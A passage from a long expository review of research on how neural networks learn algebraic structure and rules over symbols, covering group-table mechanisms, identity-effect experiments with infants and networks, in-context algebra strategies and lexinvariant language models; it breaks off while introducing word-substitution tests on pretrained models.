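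Wu and colleagues then set a demanding test for such explanations. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. For 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅, Wu and colleagues used their explanation to prove at least 95% accuracy in about a third of the time that trying every input took. They couldn't prove any useful guarantee from the coset explanation alone, although they accept that their translation of it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that couldn't be using the coset mechanism and got similar results, so those interventions are weak evidence for it. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats the two accounts as unified. But Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks, all of which had the same simple design.

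### Why representations appear

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that something like this must happen in a simplified network for any finite group. Each neuron in their network has three lists of numbers, one for the left input, one for the right input and one for the answer. Each list can be split into parts, one for each irreducible representation. During training, a representation's part of one list grows in proportion to the product of its parts of the other two. A representation that starts slightly ahead therefore tends to pull further ahead. Because the total size of each list is fixed, the others fade, and with probability one each neuron ends up with a single representation (together with its mirror image, if the two differ).

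The neurons in this network square the sum of their two inputs, which explains how a network that mostly adds can multiply. The square of *x* + *y* is *x*² + 2*xy* + *y*², and the middle term contains the product. The *x*² and *y*² terms produce smaller peaks at wrong answers. For 3 + 6 on the seven-hour clock, these are at 3 + 3 = 6 and 6 + 6 = 5. The network still picks the correct answer because its peak is twice as high.

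The theorem covers training on the complete table, so it explains where the representations come from but not why the network predicts held-out cells correctly. It also relies on an approximation for networks whose outputs are still small. He and colleagues proved that the finished network is perfectly accurate for groups in which the order of the two elements doesn't matter, but relied on experiments for other groups.

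In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained 20 networks on 40% of the table for S₅. All 20 had memorised their training cells by step 390, but the median network didn't generalise to the held-out cells until step 64,050. Each coordinate of the embeddings is a list of 120 numbers, one for each symbol. These lists can vary in 120 independent directions, but a suitable representation uses only 16, which Jeong and colleagues calculated from the table before training. When they confined the embeddings to these 16 directions and changed nothing else, the median time to generalise fell to 150 steps.

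They also confined embeddings to directions that leave some symbols indistinguishable. By their formula, a network whose embeddings encoded only whether a shuffle was odd or even could get at most one cell in 60 right, because it could not distinguish between the 60 shuffles of each kind. In networks without this constraint, the embeddings moved towards the right directions long before the held-out score rose. This fits the gradual growth of the circles that Nanda and colleagues saw, and suggests that the network spends most of the delay learning a good way to arrange the symbols.

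For S₅ the calculation leaves two equally small candidates, both four-dimensional representations. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers still find out which representations a network learns only after training it. But Wu and colleagues plausibly explain why networks learn one of the two much more often than the other. Their mechanism needs at least 25 neurons for the more common one and at least 100 for the other.

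Related structures appear even when the table isn't a group. Multiplication modulo 6 isn't a group because 2 × 3 = 0, and no further multiplication can turn 0 back into 2. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) found that a transformer trained on tables of this kind seemed to divide the symbols into separate classes and use different circles for each class.

### Looking for the concepts of algebra

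A mathematician who knows a group can usually say whether the order of combining elements matters, which element is the identity and what some of the subgroups are. In *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of these three concepts in networks trained only to fill in group tables. They trained transformers and simpler networks on tables for addition on clocks with 64 to 512 hours, rearrangements of four, five and six objects, and rotations and reflections of regular polygons.

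They first tested for commutativity, the rule that order doesn't matter, by checking whether a network gave the same answer to *a* ∘ *b* and *b* ∘ *a*, even if that answer was wrong. A perfectly accurate network passes automatically, so they also measured how often the network gave matching answers to unrelated sums that should have the same result. On a clock with 100 hours, agreement on swapped sums rose earlier in training than agreement on unrelated ones. The network's internal activity was also more similar for swapped sums. In a harder version, they trained the network without any sums containing a particular symbol. Agreement on swapped sums with that symbol fell early in training and didn't recover, though it stayed above the level expected from independent guesses.

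Kvinge and colleagues call each of these results fairly weak evidence on its own, and conclude that the networks learn some notion of commutativity that "is not robust". Part of the agreement between answers to swapped sums may come from the design of a transformer, which uses the same embedding for a symbol on either side of the operation. A transformer that makes little use of position will tend to give matching answers whether or not the table is commutative. Running the same test on a group where order matters would show how large this effect is.

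The researchers checked whether networks learned sums involving the identity *e*, such as *g* ∘ *e*, earlier than other sums. The networks did not do so in any experiment. The researchers then removed several symbols from training entirely and asked the networks to combine each with the identity. The answer is always the symbol itself, but no network reliably gave it. This second failure is hard to interpret because the test has the same extra difficulty as K ∘ Z on the letter clock. A network could treat the identity as special and still be unable to produce a symbol that was never a correct answer in training.

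The evidence that networks learn subgroups was mixed. Networks did not get sums within a subgroup right any earlier than other sums. But Kvinge and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup. The probe generally did much better with real subgroups than with random sets of the same size. Its results varied widely between runs, and on some accurate networks it scored close to chance. In transformers trained on S₅, the probe could detect the subgroup of even shuffles when training had taken more than 100 passes through the data, but not when it had taken 20 to 50.

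A failed probe doesn't show that a network makes no use of the subgroup. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had neurons for working out whether the combined shuffle was odd or even. These neurons output zero both when the two inputs are even and when they are both odd, because the result is even in either case. The probe has to tell these two cases apart. It tests what the network retains about its inputs, which the network may no longer need once it has calculated the answer. Unlike the failed probe, the experiments of Gu and colleagues on tables with 64 symbols suggest that networks do use subgroups, since their networks seemed to learn a coarse part of the answer before the exact symbol.

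### Perfect accuracy with no trace of the identity

Kvinge and colleagues leave open whether their networks never learned about the identity or learned it in a form the tests couldn't detect. They point out that a special rule for the identity would help with few cells. On the 100-hour clock, it covers 199 of 10,000 cells, while commutativity applies to the whole table. They also had no clear idea what the identity would look like in a network's internal activity.

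The mechanisms that other researchers have found suggest that learning the identity element might not show up in any distinctive way. When a network adds by rotating around circles, adding zero is a rotation of zero degrees, which the network calculates like any other, so there is no reason for it to get those sums right first. In Chughtai and colleagues' account, every answer involves the identity matrix, because the correct *c* is the one that produces it. Yet this doesn't require the network to mark any symbol as the identity.

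The symbol for zero doesn't need a special position. He and colleagues found that the starting angles for the left and right inputs were random and independent, and that only the angle for the answer had to match their sum. Someone could therefore turn the circles of left inputs and answers by 40° each and get the same results, but zero would then be at 40° among the left inputs. To find it, a researcher would have to compare the circles for the inputs and the answers, and could miss it by examining only one.

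A network can also complete a table that has no identity, such as subtraction on a clock, where *a* − 0 = *a* but 0 − *a* is usually something else. Power and colleagues' networks learned this table, although they needed more data than for addition. Gu and colleagues' networks completed tables that had been scrambled in three different ways, which would almost never have an identity or be commutative. Perfect accuracy on held-out cells is therefore poor evidence that a network has the concept of an identity or of commutativity.

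There is strong evidence that the small networks whose internals researchers have examined have learned the algebra in the sense that they contain a working model of one group, in which rotations or matrices combine as the symbols do. Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that a network also learns a general concept of an identity that it could apply to a new element or another group. Training on one fixed table does little to encourage such a concept. Training would encourage it more if the identity changed from one sequence to the next, as in *In-Context Algebra*.

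## Applying a rule to symbols absent from training

A person who is told that AA and BB are good words and AB is a bad one will probably guess that YY is good and YZ is bad. A network trained on the same words may have no basis for that guess, because nothing in its training involved Y or Z. Psychologists tested people on new symbols long before anyone ran such tests on transformers, and their experiments set the standard for networks.

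### Experiments on people

In the late 1960s, Arthur Reber began studying how people learn artificial grammars, which are sets of rules about which letters may follow which. One grammar allows the strings VTVTM and XXRVTM. People who have studied some of a grammar's strings can usually distinguish new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, though they can't state the rules. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of this research, quotes a study in which people were right 65% of the time when they said they were guessing.

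People in artificial grammar experiments may not have learned the grammar. As *Exploring Variation Between Artificial Grammar Learning Experiments* points out, researchers have long worried that people respond to familiar fragments. Someone who remembers seeing the letter pair VT often could accept any string that contains it.

People who still do well after the letters change can't be relying only on the particular letters they saw. Reber (1969) found that new letters did little harm to people's memory for strings as long as the grammar stayed the same. Altmann, Dienes and Goode (1995) switched between letters and musical tones, and people still did better than chance. But changing VTVTM to BDBDF keeps the pattern of repeats, so people might succeed by noticing where symbols repeat, without knowing the rest of the grammar.

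In 1999, Gary Marcus and three colleagues tested whether seven-month-old infants could learn a rule about which word in a sentence repeats. They played the infants two minutes of synthesised three-word sentences. Some infants heard the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", while a light flashed beside them. Infants who had learned the pattern should look longer at the light when a sentence broke it.

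Fifteen of the 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern, for an average of 9.0 seconds compared with 6.3 for the familiar one. The researchers then chose new words to make sure the infants weren't following a sequence of sound features, such as voiced and unvoiced consonants, and again 15 of 16 looked longer. The infants could still have been listening only for an immediate repeat, which ABB has and ABA lacks. A third experiment therefore compared ABB with AAB, and all 16 infants looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern.

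Claartje Levelt, who later helped repeat the study, told Leiden University's *Researchers debunk earlier study* (2022) that textbooks on language acquisition always cite it. But in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022), a close replication in several laboratories, infants looked equally long at both kinds of sentence. *ManyBabies 3*, a looser replication with 839 infants in 30 laboratories, found strong evidence that there was no effect. Neither the infants' age, which ranged from five to twelve months, nor the laboratory's method made a significant difference.

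Looking time is an indirect measure, so infants may learn the rule without it affecting how long they look. Still, the original result is now poor evidence that they learn it. The challenge to neural networks doesn't depend on infants learning the rule, because adults have no trouble with YY and YZ. Tupper and Shahriari did not know whether anyone had run exactly that experiment, but they cite similar findings with speech sounds.

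### Marcus's argument and the replies

Marcus and colleagues concluded that infants learn rules with variables (placeholders that any item can fill), as in "the first item is the same as the third". They also tested a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and predicts the next. It could not distinguish the two kinds of test sentence. They argued that this was because training adjusts the weights for each word separately, so what the network learns about "ga" doesn't carry over to "wo". Marcus later extended the argument to feed-forward networks, which process the whole input in one pass, and claimed that they could not learn a general rule for whether two things are identical.

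Several researchers who favoured neural networks replied with networks that learned at least part of the infants' task. Marcus objected that some of these networks also received examples labelled as breaking the rule, whereas the infants heard only sentences that followed it. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020) write in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* that the two sides never agreed on what kind of generalisation a network would have to show.

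### Why YY and YZ can get the same score

Tupper and Shahriari turned the dispute into a mathematical question. L(D, w) is the score a learning algorithm gives the word w after training on the data D. The transformation τ swaps Y and Z when either is the second letter of a word and changes nothing else. It leaves AA, BB and AB unchanged but turns YY into YZ.

No training word contains Y or Z, so τ leaves the training data unchanged, which we can write as τ(D) = D. Suppose that the algorithm is also indifferent to τ:

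L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

This is the relabelling symmetry from training on a scrambled alphabet, except that it applies to only one position in the word. The result follows in one line:

L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY).

The algorithm can't give YY a higher score than YZ. For a network that starts with random weights, the two scores are equal on average.

The difficult part is establishing which networks are indifferent to τ. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* proves this indifference for networks that first multiply the input by trainable weights and are trained for a fixed number of gradient descent steps, with or without weight decay. The random starting weights must again favour neither version, and τ must rotate or reflect the letters' codes.

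One-hot (localist) codes meet the condition on τ. The swap exchanges the two input units that represent Y and Z in second position. Both units were off throughout training, so their weights are still random. Adding layers does not help, because later layers receive information about these units only through those weights.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that more training data does not help either. A fully connected network (one in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer) gives matching and mismatched words in unseen letters the same average score, *a*. If the correct scores are +1 for "same" and −1 for "different", the average squared error is at least (*a* − 1)² on matching words and at least (*a* + 1)² on mismatched ones. For any *a*, the error on at least one kind of word is therefore 1 or more, and always answering zero would give an error of 1 on both.

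Tupper and Shahriari checked the prediction by training networks on the 24 matching words from AA to XX and 48 mismatched words, and repeated this 40 times. With one-hot codes, AA scored close to 1, while YY and ZZ scored about 0.3. Mismatched words containing Y or Z scored between 0.3 and 0.5.

The outcome is less clear when the letters' codes overlap. Tupper and Shahriari also tried codes that were random mixtures of 0s and 1s, and their networks still gave YY and YZ the same score. But in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, where each code had exactly three 1s among its 26 digits, the networks scored YY higher than YZ on average, though they were far from perfect. The papers also used different training methods, so it is hard to know what caused the different results.

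*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* also tested random codes at right angles to one another. Networks given these codes failed completely, even though every input unit had been active during training. Unused input units are therefore only one possible cause of the problem.

### What changes with a shared embedding table

The proof requires swapping Y and Z in the second position without changing the first. This is possible when each position has its own input weights, but a transformer uses one embedding table for all positions. Swapping the rows for Y and Z in that table turns YY into ZZ and YZ into ZY. The symmetry then implies only that YY and ZZ have the same average score, and that YZ and ZY do too if the task treats them alike. The correct rule also satisfies these equalities, so the argument no longer rules it out.

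Suppose Y and Z have the random embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and training never changes them. The network can compare two symbols by multiplying their first numbers, multiplying their second numbers, and adding the results. Comparing Y with itself gives 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and comparing Y with Z gives 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The network can therefore detect a match between symbols that were absent from training. Attention, the part of a transformer that selects which earlier symbols to use, relies on similar comparisons but first multiplies the embeddings by trained matrices.

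Sharing weights between positions does not guarantee success. In *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning*, D'Inverno, Brugiapaglia and Ravanelli (2023) found that graph neural networks, which process items linked in a network, failed on unseen letters with one-hot codes, even though they apply the same weights to both letters.

### Learning equality from random vectors

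Geiger and colleagues agreed with Marcus that networks with one-hot codes can't learn equality in general, but showed that a plain feed-forward network can learn it if each object is represented by a list of random numbers. Their network received two lists of ten numbers and had to classify them as the same or different. On objects that had not appeared in training, it did better than chance almost immediately and was nearly perfect after somewhat more than 1,000 training examples.

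This is consistent with the theorem. When 26 letters have orthogonal codes in 26 dimensions, the training letters A to X leave two dimensions unused, and τ can act on those without changing the training data. But hundreds of random training objects in only ten dimensions span the space. Any linear transformation that leaves them all unchanged must also leave new objects unchanged, so no suitable τ exists.

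Geiger and colleagues also wrote down weights that solve the task. For each of the ten places in the lists, one unit subtracts the second number from the first and another does the reverse. Each outputs zero if its result is negative, so the two outputs add up to the size of the difference. If the differences for all ten places add up to zero, the objects are the same. This calculation works for any two lists, so it behaves much like a rule with variables, but the designers didn't build it in. They did give each object the same list of numbers wherever it appeared, which the network needs in order to compare objects.

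Geiger and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on ABA sequences without showing it any that broke the rule, which met Marcus's objection to the earlier replies. Such networks normally predict the next symbol from a fixed vocabulary, so they never learn to predict a new one. This network instead produced a list of numbers, and the object whose own list was closest was taken as its answer. It learned to continue ABA sequences with new objects. In another experiment, a network trained only to compare single objects could also tell, without further training, whether two pairs showed the same relation, as AA and BB do.

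### Why the training symbols need variety

The infants' patterns ABA and ABB are examples of the templates that Boix-Adserà and colleagues study. They trained ordinary transformers to distinguish the two patterns and tested them on symbols that were absent from training. The transformers succeeded, but needed a surprisingly large amount of data for such a simple task. The larger training sets also contained more distinct symbols, so these experiments can't show whether the number of examples or the number of symbols mattered more.

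Their theorem does separate them. For a simplified transformer, the error on unseen symbols is, with high probability, at most

C√(log(1/δ)/*n*) + C√(1/ρ).

Here *n* is the number of training examples, δ is a small allowed probability of failure, and C is a constant that depends on the task. The diversity ρ is 1 divided by the probability that the most common filler symbol appears in an example. If two placeholders draw different symbols from 100 equally likely ones, each symbol has a 1 in 50 chance of appearing, so ρ is 50. With 10,000 symbols, ρ is 5,000.

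A million more examples with the same 100 symbols would shrink the first term but not the second. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that a network trained on few symbols must fail. But it fits the intuition that a general rule is more useful to a network trained on thousands of symbols than to one shown only A and B, which can learn facts about those two symbols instead.

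The proof depends on a grid that records which positions in a string contain the same symbol. For AA, every entry in the grid is 1. For AB, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are 0, because each letter matches only itself. CC has the same grid as AA, and CD has the same grid as AB. A transformer can use this grid to compute how similar two strings are, so it can group CC with AA. In the simplified setting, a fully connected network computes similarity only from the number of positions at which two strings agree, so AA is no more similar to CC than to CD.

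In this simplified transformer, only the last layer learns, and the network is infinitely wide. Boix-Adserà and colleagues confirmed that training only the last layer of a real transformer also works, but it takes more data than training all of it. A transformer's attention units, called heads, compare embeddings after multiplying them by trained matrices. To make the grid easier to use, the researchers added a direct comparison of the embeddings to each head, scaled by one trainable number. This reduced the data needed on several tasks by about a factor of ten.

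Musat and colleagues found another reason why familiar symbols can make it harder for a network to learn a general rule. In their version of the "a b … a" task, common symbols have a usual partner, which the network can memorise. Rare symbols don't, and they get new embeddings each time, so the network has to look up the answer in the sequence, using a mechanism called an induction head.

In a two-layer transformer, the network memorised the common pairs first. Once it could predict those pairs from memory, they produced almost no error, and so gave the induction head almost nothing to learn from. Musat and colleagues prove that the training signal for the induction head falls to a fraction

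*f* + (1 − *f*)*v*

of its original strength. Here *f* is the share of examples that involve rare symbols, and *v* is the share of the remaining examples in which a common symbol has an unusual partner. If both are 10%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the induction head learns from about a fifth of the original signal. More rare symbols or more unusual partners would speed it up. So would repeating the relevant pair within a sequence, because in a long sequence two occurrences give roughly twice the signal.

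These results apply to attention-only transformers whose weights start in a special form, in which each component has a simple interpretation. Musat and colleagues prove that training preserves this form, but they have only experimental evidence that networks starting from ordinary random weights move towards it.

### When the answer is a new symbol

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also study the harder kind of test, in which the answer is a new symbol, as with K ∘ Z on the letter clock. In the simplest case, they train a transformer to answer A with A, B with B and C with C, then test it on D.

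They prove that, as the embeddings get longer, the amount by which early training reduces the error on D shrinks toward zero. Long random embeddings are almost at right angles to one another, so training on A, B and C changes how the network handles those three directions but barely affects how it handles D. In their experiments, transformers with longer embeddings were worse at copying. The proof covers only the start of training for a single attention layer, so it doesn't rule out later success.

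The remedy is again to add one trainable number per head, which lets the head pass on a scaled copy of the embedding it selected without going through the trained matrices. The network scores each possible answer by comparing its output with that symbol's embedding, so a copy of D's embedding gives D the highest score. The network can learn to use this route from training on A, B and C, and the route then works for D too.

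This solution requires the network to use the same embedding table for its input and output. If the tables are separate, Tupper and Shahriari's argument applies again. We could swap the output rows for two unseen symbols, D and E, without changing the training data. On average over many runs, a network given D would therefore be as likely to answer E as D.

Some language models may develop something like these direct routes during ordinary training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned to distinguish ABA from ABB better when it started from pretrained weights than from random ones. Several of its pretrained heads already contained a strong direct comparison of embeddings. Adding both remedies to an untrained GPT-2 required only 288 parameters on top of its 117 million, and made it slightly better at predicting Wikipedia text. This suggests that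 the direct routes help with more than artificial puzzles, although the paper doesn't establish that they caused the pretrained model's advantage.

### Building the invariance in

Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, designed a transformer that cannot treat interchangeable symbols differently. It makes a separate copy of the input, called a stream, for each such symbol. For the formula "p and not q", the stream for p contains "this and not other", and the stream for q contains "other and not this". All streams go through the same weights. Renaming p and q only changes the order of the streams, and the network combines them by averaging, which doesn't depend on order. So the network must give the same answer for the renamed formula, with the names changed. A symbol that never appeared in training gets its own stream.

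In a formula with p, q and r, the stream for p can't distinguish q from r because it represents both as "other". The network therefore also builds a combined version of the input, which takes the result at each symbol's position from that symbol's own stream, and the streams can use this version. Without this step, accuracy on one test fell from 95% to 72%.

That test used propositional logic. The network got a formula such as "p or q, but not both" and had to find true and false values that satisfy it. It had trained on formulas with up to five symbols and was tested on formulas with up to ten. It did better than an ordinary transformer whose training data included all ten symbols. The new design had little advantage in a second task, which used formulas about events over time. Işık and Li suggest that this task depends more on reasoning about time than on keeping track of how symbols relate.

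The benefit was clearest when the training data contained a misleading pattern. Işık and Li renamed the symbols in the training data so that they always first appeared in the same order in the answers. An ordinary transformer's accuracy on propositional logic fell from 95.6% to 41.6%, presumably because it had learned to rely on that order. The new design scored 98.0%, while an earlier method that gives each symbol a partly random embedding scored 93.3%, so most of the improvement is possible without an exact guarantee.

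A network guaranteed to be consistent can still be wrong. When Işık and Li trained their network on a tenth of the data, it gave equivalent answers under every renaming but was right only 70% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which has no such guarantee, solved 99.7% of the propositional problems, but for formulas with five symbols, almost every renaming led it to a different solution. Nearly all of these solutions could be correct because many formulas have several. A test that only compares answers before and after renaming would therefore count some correct answers as mistakes.

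The network processes a separate stream for each symbol, which is manageable for ten symbols but would take a lot of computation for a program with hundreds of variables. It also creates these streams only from symbols in the input, so it can't introduce a new name, which writing a program or a proof often requires.

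## Symbols whose meaning changes from one sequence to the next

When symbols change roles in every sequence, a network can't store those roles in its embeddings, but its other weights can hold general knowledge, such as how an identity element behaves. Researchers have trained networks with such changing symbols on algebra and ordinary text.

### Algebra with new letters in every sequence

Todd and colleagues used eleven groups. Eight were clocks with 3 to 10 hours, known as cyclic groups. The other three were dihedral groups, which consist of the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, a square or a regular pentagon. The order of the two inputs often matters in a dihedral group, unlike on a clock. For example, turning a triangle and then flipping it can leave it in a different position from flipping it first.

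The groups in any one sequence have at most 16 members in total, because each member needs its own letter. A sequence might combine the five-hour clock with the eight symmetries of a square, using 13 letters to write its 200 facts, such as "dc = c".

The main network was a transformer with four layers of eight attention heads each. By the end of a 200-fact sequence, about 90% of the questions repeated an earlier fact, so the network could answer them by copying. The researchers therefore tested it on facts that had not appeared earlier in the sequence, in either order. Accuracy on these stayed low early in training, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The network needed to see more facts in the sequence when the group was larger.

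Networks trained on several groups per sequence learned to answer such questions sooner than networks trained on one group at a time, even though mixing groups makes each sequence harder. Todd and colleagues suggest this is partly because mixed sequences repeat fewer facts, so copying works less often.

They also tested the network on tables that were not in its training data, which had included only two of the five groups with eight members. The results table shows how the network did on the other three and on structures that lack some of a group's properties.

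| Structure | What its table must satisfy | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen groups | Associativity, an identity and inverses | Nearly 100% |
| Semigroup | Associativity | Nearly 100%, given enough facts |
| Quasigroup | Each symbol once in every row and column | At most 50% |
| Magma | Nothing further | Close to zero |

The network fails on magmas because the other cells of an arbitrary table contain no information about a missing one. Its success on semigroups is harder to interpret, because a network can sometimes do well without reasoning from associativity when the table is very repetitive (for example, when every product is the same symbol).

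### Five ways to answer one question

One of the paper's sequences reads:

kb = i, dc = c, cl = p, jp = l, dp = p, en = e, bb = n, pj = l, dp =

The answer is p. The facts about d, c, l, p and j fit the five-hour clock, with those letters standing for 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order. The other letters belong to a different group.

The simplest way to get p is to copy it from "dp = p" earlier in the sequence. If that fact were missing but "pd = p" were there, the network could swap the order, which always works in clock arithmetic but not in every group.

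Without either fact, the network could still use "dc = c". In a group, only the identity leaves another member unchanged, so d must be the identity and dp must be p.

It could also eliminate the other letters. The answer has to be d, c, l, p or j, because those are the letters that occur in facts involving d or p. In a group, combining d with two different letters gives two different results, so "dc = c" rules out c. For the same reason, "jp = l" rules out l. If the sequence also contained "lp = d" and "cp = j", only p would be left.

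Finally, the network could chain facts together by associativity. Since cl = p,

dp = d(cl) = (dc)l = cl = p.

A network could reach a correct answer by more than one strategy, so Todd and colleagues built a separate set of test sequences for each strategy, containing the facts that strategy needs. They removed any earlier copy of the fact being tested, except in the tests of copying. They also removed reversed copies from the tests of the last three strategies. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each sequence length.

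| Strategy | 5 facts | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Swapping the order | 92 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Spotting the identity | 94 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Eliminating answers | 57 | 97 | 92 | 76 |
| Chaining by associativity | 65 | 60.2 | 56.5 | 40 |

With 50 facts, the network is nearly perfect on everything except associativity. Elimination becomes less reliable in longer sequences, which may partly explain the poor result on quasigroups. On the quasigroup questions that elimination can solve, accuracy reaches 100% at around 50 facts.

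A network's overall score is a poor predictor of how well it handles associativity. In a comparison of different designs, a four-layer and an eight-layer network both got 99.4% of ordinary held-out questions right, but on the associativity test the four-layer network scored 85.9% and the eight-layer network scored 51.6%.

Todd and colleagues also wrote a program for each strategy to measure how many ordinary held-out questions it could solve. Averaged over sequence lengths, spotting the identity solved 28.7%, elimination another 39.1% and associativity another 16.9%. The total of 84.7% is close to the network's accuracy of 87.3%, but it includes every question that associativity could solve. If the network gets only about 60% of those right, the three strategies account for correct answers to roughly 78% of all the questions. The other nine points or so of the network's accuracy would then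 come from strategies nobody has identified or from lucky guesses among the few remaining letters.

### The head that copies wrong answers

To find which part of the network does the copying, the researchers ran the network on a sequence that contained the answer and recorded the output of one attention head. They then inserted that output while the network processed a sequence in which copying was impossible, and measured how much the probability of the copied answer rose. One head in the last layer raised it by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08.

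The same head handles reversed facts. On clocks, the letter it promoted most was correct in 97% of these cases. In dihedral groups, that letter was correct in only 32.5% of cases, but in 97% it was still the letter the head attended to most. The head therefore copies the answer to the reversed fact even when the order matters. When the researchers added the false fact "kc = j" to a sequence that already contained "kc = f", the head promoted both j and f. Todd and colleagues explain on their project page that other mechanisms refine the prediction, so the network doesn't have to rely on this head alone.

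The model uses two heads to answer identity questions. For "dp =", one head raises the scores of both d and p. Earlier facts show that d is the identity, so the copying head then lowers the score of d, leaving p with the highest score.

The researchers also triggered this process artificially. In 5,000 sequences whose final questions did not involve the identity, they shifted the network's internal activity in the direction that separates identity questions from others. The network then answered with one of the two letters in the question 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand letter look like the identity, the network chose the right-hand letter 96.1% of the time.

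Elimination depends on which letters are in the same group as the letters in the question and which letters earlier facts rule out. The researchers found a separate part of the network's activity for each of these two sets. When they transplanted the group-membership part from one sequence to another, the network gave the answer implied by the new combination 99.8% of the time. Several heads help rule out letters. One mainly uses facts with the same left-hand letter as the question and lowers the scores of their answers, and another does the same for the right-hand letter.

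These mechanisms are quite different from the circles that networks develop when the letters of a clock keep their meanings. They also include special treatment of the identity, which Kvinge and colleagues looked for but did not find in networks trained on fixed tables.

### Does the network know the rules of a group?

Only one of the network's four reliable strategies, spotting the identity, corresponds directly to a condition that defines a group. Copying a fact works for any table. Swapping the order of the symbols gives wrong answers in many groups. Elimination works whenever each symbol appears once in every row and column, whether or not the table is a group.

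*Open Problem* (2026), which discusses how networks fill in incomplete tables, notes that the tables of both groups and quasigroups contain each symbol once in every row and column. Associativity makes a group so compact to describe, and it is also where Todd and colleagues' network is weakest. Some tables have this row-and-column property and an identity but aren't associative, and the smallest of these have five symbols. The network's reliable strategies would treat such a table just like a group, so its success on unseen groups doesn't show that it has learned what distinguishes the two.

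This weakness may come from the training data rather than a limit of transformers. In ordinary training sequences, associativity solves only 3.6% of questions beyond those that the other strategies can handle, so learning it would have helped the network little. It was also the last of these skills to appear in the runs the researchers examined. A good test of this explanation would be to train on sequences in which only associativity gives the answer.

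The network's handling of the identity counts as a rule, because it uses a fact about c to answer a question about p, and does so for letters whose roles change in every sequence. A look-up table of memorised answers couldn't do this. The network seems to have learned one of the conditions for a group and some useful consequences of the others, but not the full definition.

### Text in which every symbol is new

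In 2023, Huang and colleagues had already tried changing the symbols of ordinary text. Their lexinvariant network gets new random embeddings for every sequence, and uses the same embedding to read a symbol and to score it as a possible next symbol. It can't recognise the letter e by its embedding, but it can learn that English has a very common letter that often ends words, and look for a symbol that fits this pattern.

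Context can reveal whether symbols have been swapped. Suppose a language has only two texts, babbbb and ababab, and someone may have swapped a and b. A reader who has seen "aba" might be reading ababab as written or babbbb with the letters swapped, which gives abaaaa. The next letter could therefore be b or a. If it is b, only ababab fits, and the reader can predict the rest.

An ideal reader of a longer text would consider every possible substitution π and give more weight to those that fit the text so far:

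p′(next | text) = Σ P(π | text) × p(π⁻¹(next) | π⁻¹(text)).

The sum runs over all substitutions, p gives the probabilities in the original language, and π⁻¹ undoes the substitution. Huang and colleagues proved that, for any language, this reader's predictions approach those of a reader who knows the substitution. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the average difference between their predictions is very likely to be at most ε once the text contains about *d*/ε⁴ symbols, where *d* is the vocabulary size.

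The proof works even if the reader can't identify every symbol, just as a person can fill in the five-hour clock without knowing whether T or B stands for 1. Each new symbol either gives information about the substitution or is about equally likely under every substitution that is still plausible.

The guarantee is very conservative. For 130 distinct characters and an average difference of 0.1, *d*/ε⁴ is 1.3 million characters, but the lexinvariant network the researchers trained, a transformer with 150 million weights, came fairly close to an ordinary model after 511. Its perplexity at that point was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the ordinary model. A perplexity of 2 means that a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely symbols. Near the start of a text, the gap between the two models was about nine times the ordinary model's average perplexity.

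The gap closed faster on computer code, which has a more regular structure than prose. It closed much more slowly when the vocabulary had 32,000 words and word pieces, because few of them occur often enough in a 512-symbol text to reveal their roles.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the network's internal activity encoded which character each symbol stood for. They trained a small probe to predict the original character from the activity at a single position. By the last 100 characters of a text, a majority vote of the probe's predictions identified 99.6% of the characters correctly on average. The probe was trained on the correct characters, but it never saw the rest of the text, so the network must have done most of the deciphering.

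In one example, z replaces b in a story about a man called Joe and his "zat". The probe's main candidates for z were at first b, h, c and m, since Joe could be carrying a bat, a hat, a cat or a mat. The wind then blows the "zat" "zackward", and by the end of the story the probe has settled on b. (Whether recovering a symbol's role amounts to knowing its meaning is a separate question.)

The lexinvariant network was also better than the ordinary network at tasks with randomly chosen symbols. When both worked with single characters and had trained on the same broad collection of text, the lexinvariant network got 91.8% right on looking up entries in a short table, compared with 48.5% for the ordinary network. For most practical purposes, though, the lexinvariant network would need an extremely long context to define all the necessary words and facts.

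*Dual Process Learning* (2024) found that networks can develop an ability to work with randomly embedded symbols and then lose it as ordinary training continues. Networks kept the ability if the researchers periodically replaced all the embeddings with new random ones.

### Consistent and random substitution in pretrained models

A pretrained model must override what it learned about a word when a substitution changes the word's role. To test this, Fang and colleagues replaced words only with others of similar frequency and left the answer labels unchanged. Where possible, they chose examples that contained the words replaced in the test question.

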